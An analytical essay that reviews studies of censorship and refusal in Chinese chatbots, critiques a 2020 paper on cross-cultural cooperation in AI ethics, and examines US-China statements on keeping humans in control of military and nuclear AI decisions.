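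When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when the researchers excluded refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

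Weak technology or Chinese training data might explain such results without any pressure from regulators. To test this, Pan and Xu looked at 30 less sensitive questions on which China permits some public discussion, and found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models. When they asked the questions in English, all the models refused less often, but the difference between Chinese and American models remained larger than the difference between languages. Training data may contribute to the gap, but it does not explain all of it.

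ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one whose version predated the 2023 measures. We would expect this if the rules caused the refusals, but it is a single model, and its academic origins might explain its openness. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish cause. I would say only that the pattern fits deliberate restriction better than it fits the alternatives they tested.

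Most of those nine models date from 2023. Cui and colleagues tested 20 models, including much newer ones, with 2,303 questions in Chinese. They scored the answers against China's content requirements. The Chinese models complied more often in all six categories, with the widest gap on the constitution and core socialist values and a narrow one on commercial matters. The overall gap was smaller than people assume, and five of the eleven foreign models met the compliance threshold. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, just above the Chinese model Qwen3 at 98.0%.

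These results do not contradict Pan and Xu's, because the two teams measured different things. Many of the benchmark's questions could elicit harmful answers that developers everywhere train their models to avoid, and a model can comply by refusing. An accurate account of a dissident's arrest counts as a success in Pan and Xu's study, but a judge applying China's requirements might mark it as a violation.

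Foreign models are also an imperfect baseline. Fortune (2026) reports that research in *Nature* found signs of Chinese state-coordinated media in the training of American models. Several versions of Claude and GPT reproduced distinctive phrases from such media at rates from 3% to nearly 10%.

Counting refusals also misses answers that are fluent but slanted. A model can stop refusing and still present events the government's way, so *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) scores refusal and state-aligned framing separately. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model left out the mechanisms of blocking and explained that the government manages the internet according to law, to create a "clean space" for its users.

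## The argument that East and West misunderstand each other

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* that much of the mistrust between China and the West rests on mistakes. Better translation might help with some Western worries about Chinese AI, but it will not help with a chatbot that refuses to discuss a protest.

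The paper grew out of a workshop in July 2019. The participants came from Cambridge, Bath, Hong Kong, Peking, Fudan and Keio universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. Several had attended or knew of meetings about Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese participants.

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and Yang Liu worked at Cambridge, Yi Zeng at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Zhe Liu at Peking University. All but Whittlestone also belonged to a joint China–UK research centre in Beijing, so the authors already practised the cooperation they recommend.

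The authors use the Beijing AI Principles as evidence that Chinese and foreign principles overlap. The paper does not mention that Zeng, one of its authors, led the drafting of those principles. The quoted phrases do appear in the document, but a lead drafter is better placed to explain what it was meant to achieve than to judge how far outsiders should trust it. The authors also cite two surveys as evidence of the overlap, Zeng's 2018 comparison and one by Jobin and colleagues, but neither covers the Beijing principles.

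### What the authors claim

Their main claim is that misunderstandings undermine trust more, relative to fundamental disagreements, than people often suppose. This is weaker than it sounds. If people thought misunderstanding caused a tenth of the mistrust and it really caused a fifth, the claim would be true, but most of the mistrust would still have other causes. Their paper gives examples but no measurements.

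They add that people who disagree about abstract values can sometimes still agree on what to do, and that cooperation does not require agreement about everything. Countries may need different standards for healthcare AI, for instance, where cultures can weigh the trade-offs differently. They need common rules more urgently for military AI, because automated systems could escalate a conflict faster than people can follow it.

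### Privacy and the police

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues first discuss the common assumption that China regulates data loosely because Chinese culture places less value on privacy. They reply that such claims usually come without much evidence, and that China does enforce privacy standards. In November 2019 the Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for failing to meet them, and in December the industry ministry named 41 apps that had to change. They also note that America and Europe define and regulate privacy differently, which Chinese observers often miss because they think of the West as America.

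The ministry that banned the 100 apps also runs the police. MERICS writes that China's data rules restrict companies but leave the government with "nearly unrestrained power" to use citizens' data for public security and law enforcement.

The same analysts give good evidence that Chinese people care about privacy. When the head of Baidu said in 2018 that they were less sensitive about it and more willing to trade it for convenience, social media users objected fiercely. In a 2019 survey, over 70% of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. That year someone sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing face scans at its entrance, and won.

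Since then the rules for companies have become stricter. The Personal Information Protection Law, in effect since November 2021, also covers state bodies, but Article 35 excuses them from notifying people when notice would impede their official duties. Under rules in force since June 2025, a business may not make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would serve the same purpose. The same rules, which the police ministry helped to issue, permit facial recognition cameras in public places when public security requires them. Outsiders would be mistaken to think that Chinese people don't value privacy, but they are right to worry about what the Chinese state can find out about its citizens.

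### Social credit

The authors' next example is the social credit system, which Western politicians and newspapers have presented as Orwellian control by a single score. Citing several scholars, the authors answer that it is a web of separate platforms, that financial institutions issue most of the scores, and that many of the measures target problems such as fraud and corruption in local government.

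This correction is still accurate. In March 2025 the central offices of the party and the government issued 23 measures for improving the system. They include sharing credit records, penalising untrustworthy conduct and letting people repair their records, but they do not create a single score for every citizen.

But a blacklist can punish a government critic without any score. The authors cite a Washington Post article whose title calls fears of the system "probably overblown" but adds that "it will still be chilling". They agree that there are likely to be genuine reasons for concern, but give them only one sentence. They also quote the observation that blacklists and widespread surveillance already exist in democracies such as the United States. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks these practices are unique to China, but not to someone who asks whether a person on the list can sue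 the government and tell the newspapers about it.

### "A" or "the"

The authors' third example comes from China's 2017 plan for AI. They give one of its goals for 2030 as becoming "a primary AI innovation center of the world". A well-known English translation renders this goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, took this to mean that "By 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI", and stressed that the Chinese government had said so.

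Chinese has no articles, so the original allows both translations. MERICS was still using the stronger one in 2021. The softer one came from workshop participants and from an essay by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. That version may well be closer to the plan's tone, but Fu Ying had spent her career presenting China's intentions to foreigners. The same passage also calls for Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level overall by 2030, so Schmidt exaggerated an ambition that was in the plan.

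These examples all involve outsiders' mistakes, but some mistrust comes from things outsiders understood correctly. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues list the use of AI to track Uighurs among the developments that may contribute to mistrust, along with American uses of AI in immigration control and criminal risk assessment. A reader who learned more about the tracking might well trust the Chinese government less.

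The authors recommend translating key documents into several languages, moving the major conferences between continents and setting up exchanges for doctoral students and postdocs. They also want joint research into the evidence behind supposed differences in values. They cite as a precedent the arms control experts who helped America and Russia reach a shared understanding of the nuclear problem during the Cold War. These proposals are sensible and fairly cheap, but they are aimed at scholars, and the authors acknowledge leaving power and political tension largely to later research.

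### The same rule for different reasons

The idea that people can agree in practice while disagreeing about values comes partly from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people settle a particular case without settling the theory behind it. One judge may hold that a landlord must return a deposit because the landlord promised to, and another because the rule deters dishonesty in the rental market. They can issue the same order without discussing what law is for.

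The philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus is more demanding. Each group must support the shared norm for its own moral reasons, so that it would not drop the norm when the balance of power changed. The authors take an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Buddhism and Western philosophy differ over the importance of the human agent and its place in the cosmos, yet both seem able to support the same human rights.

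The paper also cites the Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty as an agreement that would have been impossible if countries first had to agree on fundamental ethics. The example is awkward because no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and the states that did join had less to give up.

They suggest that agreement on norms and practical guidelines may matter much more than global consensus on fundamental values. They see such consensus as the aim of many recent proposals, including the search for "global agreement" by Jobin and colleagues. Anyone who cites the two papers together for the view that East and West share the same values is therefore misreading at least one of them.

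Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, objected in 2009 that shared norms with different justifications risk becoming too "thin", with no normative content left. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is more robust when several moral traditions support it, since it does not depend on any one of them. They agree with Wong that it would be worrying if cultures reached agreement for reasons with little moral content, or if one culture used pragmatic arguments to force its values on the rest.

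The reply describes a good consensus but doesn't explain how to recognise one. Every tradition can endorse "AI should benefit humanity", but their agreement doesn't make the principle require anything more. A more useful test is whether the parties can name something the norm forbids that one of them would otherwise want to do.

### Delivery riders and chatbots

The paper never discusses harmony. It quotes from the Beijing AI Principles and the Governance Principles, but only passages about other things. It does list some "deep and fundamental disagreements" as likely to remain, including one over the relationship between the individual, society and the state. Social harmony is an ideal about that relationship, so the paper is poor support for the view that the dispute over harmony and dissent is a misunderstanding.

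Its method can still be applied to harmony. Zeng criticised delivery algorithms for pushing riders to break traffic rules. Two countries might consider banning platforms from setting delivery times that riders can meet only by breaking those rules. A European liberal could support the ban because workers have a right not to be put in danger for someone else's profit. A follower of Chenyang Li could support it because a relation in which one party gains by wearing out the other is not harmonious. They would not need to agree on whether rights or relationships come first. An inspector in either country could check compliance by comparing the app's deadlines with the time the route takes at legal speeds. The ban also passes the test for thinness, because it forbids something that platforms have done for money.

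A rule on political speech is harder to agree on. Suppose the same two countries are deciding what a chatbot should do when a user asks about a recent protest. The liberal one wants it to give an accurate account, including the protesters' complaints. Chinese law bans generated content that undermines social stability, and officials decide what does. The negotiators could settle on the kind of thin norm that Wong warned about, such as that chatbots should "provide responsible information on public affairs". Both governments could then say that they were complying, even though the chatbot would describe the protest in one country and refuse to in the other.

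Misunderstanding does not explain this failure, since each side could read a perfect translation of the other's law and still reject it. Nor is the failure simply a clash between Chinese and Western culture. Yan Ying's frank minister would be a good model for a chatbot that advises officials, and a liberal could agree to a rule requiring such frankness. Some Chinese thinkers might well extend the rule to chatbots that serve ordinary citizens, and the internet users who joke about being "harmonised" might welcome it. But even if philosophers reached a consensus on such a rule, it would not bind the party.

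The case for seeking shared rules rather than shared values may also be temporary. The paper says that if AI systems exceed human intelligence, and avoiding catastrophe depends on designing them to follow humanity's values, global consensus on values will become much more important and urgent. Negotiators could then no longer leave harmony as each side's private reason for accepting a common rule. They would have to decide whether to design AI systems to follow it and which version to use.

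### Culture as an excuse

Pak-Hang Wong returned to the subject in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), which describes two ways malicious actors can use culture to disregard an ethical value or justify violating it. They can claim that the local culture lacks the value, for example that people in a country do not care about privacy. They can also claim that the culture upholds a conflicting value, for example that state intervention is good.

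The remark by Baidu's head has the first form, whatever its motive, and came from a company. The public reaction showed that such a claim can be unreliable even when it comes from inside the culture. An official who defended censorship in the name of harmony would be using the second form. The official might be sincere, and might be right that many citizens value harmony, but neither would show that those citizens want the censored posts deleted.

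But Wong's main argument is that people who answer the problem of culture by appealing to universal human rights have neglected cultural difference, although human rights theorists have long recognised its importance. Wong argues that a human rights approach to AI needs to consider cultural values for both philosophical and practical reasons. This position therefore does not support dismissing harmony without considering it.

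The Carnegie Council essay *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) distinguishes a core of "thin" rights, such as freedom from slavery, genocide and arbitrary killing, from "thick" rights that lack universal agreement. Governments accused of violating the core rights seldom defend themselves on cultural grounds. Culture plays a larger part in disputes over thick rights, though even these are often about which right comes first. Political speech is not among the essay's examples of core rights, so we should expect appeals to harmony more often in disputes about speech than in disputes about killing.

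### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

A meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 tested the claim about practical agreement on the subject that the 2020 paper had identified as urgent. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. In the same interview, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks and defended restrictions on selling chips to China. If his account is accurate, the two governments agreed on a rule despite having little trust in each other.

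The Chinese account is different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The sentence reports Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. Elsewhere the article reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for relations, so it could have reported an agreement on AI in the same way. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne quotes a written text of the agreement that Bessent described.

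Without a text, we have only Bessent's wording, which is inconsistent. In one sentence, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that picks one truck out of a convoy is making a military decision, but perhaps not taking a major action. "Involved" is also weak, since it could cover an officer who approves a list of targets without time to read it. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, more than a week after the meeting, that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

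An earlier agreement supports ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues better. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's version of the story adds that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. The agreement concerns one clearly defined decision, and both governments put it in writing. They may have given up little by agreeing, since neither is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

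Vague wording has been a recurring problem in talks between the Chinese and American governments. When they agreed in 2023 to discuss AI, the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). In 2026 they agreed to pursue "strategic stability", a phrase they define differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Scholars who know both languages could help by asking each side what its words would forbid before the leaders announce an agreement.
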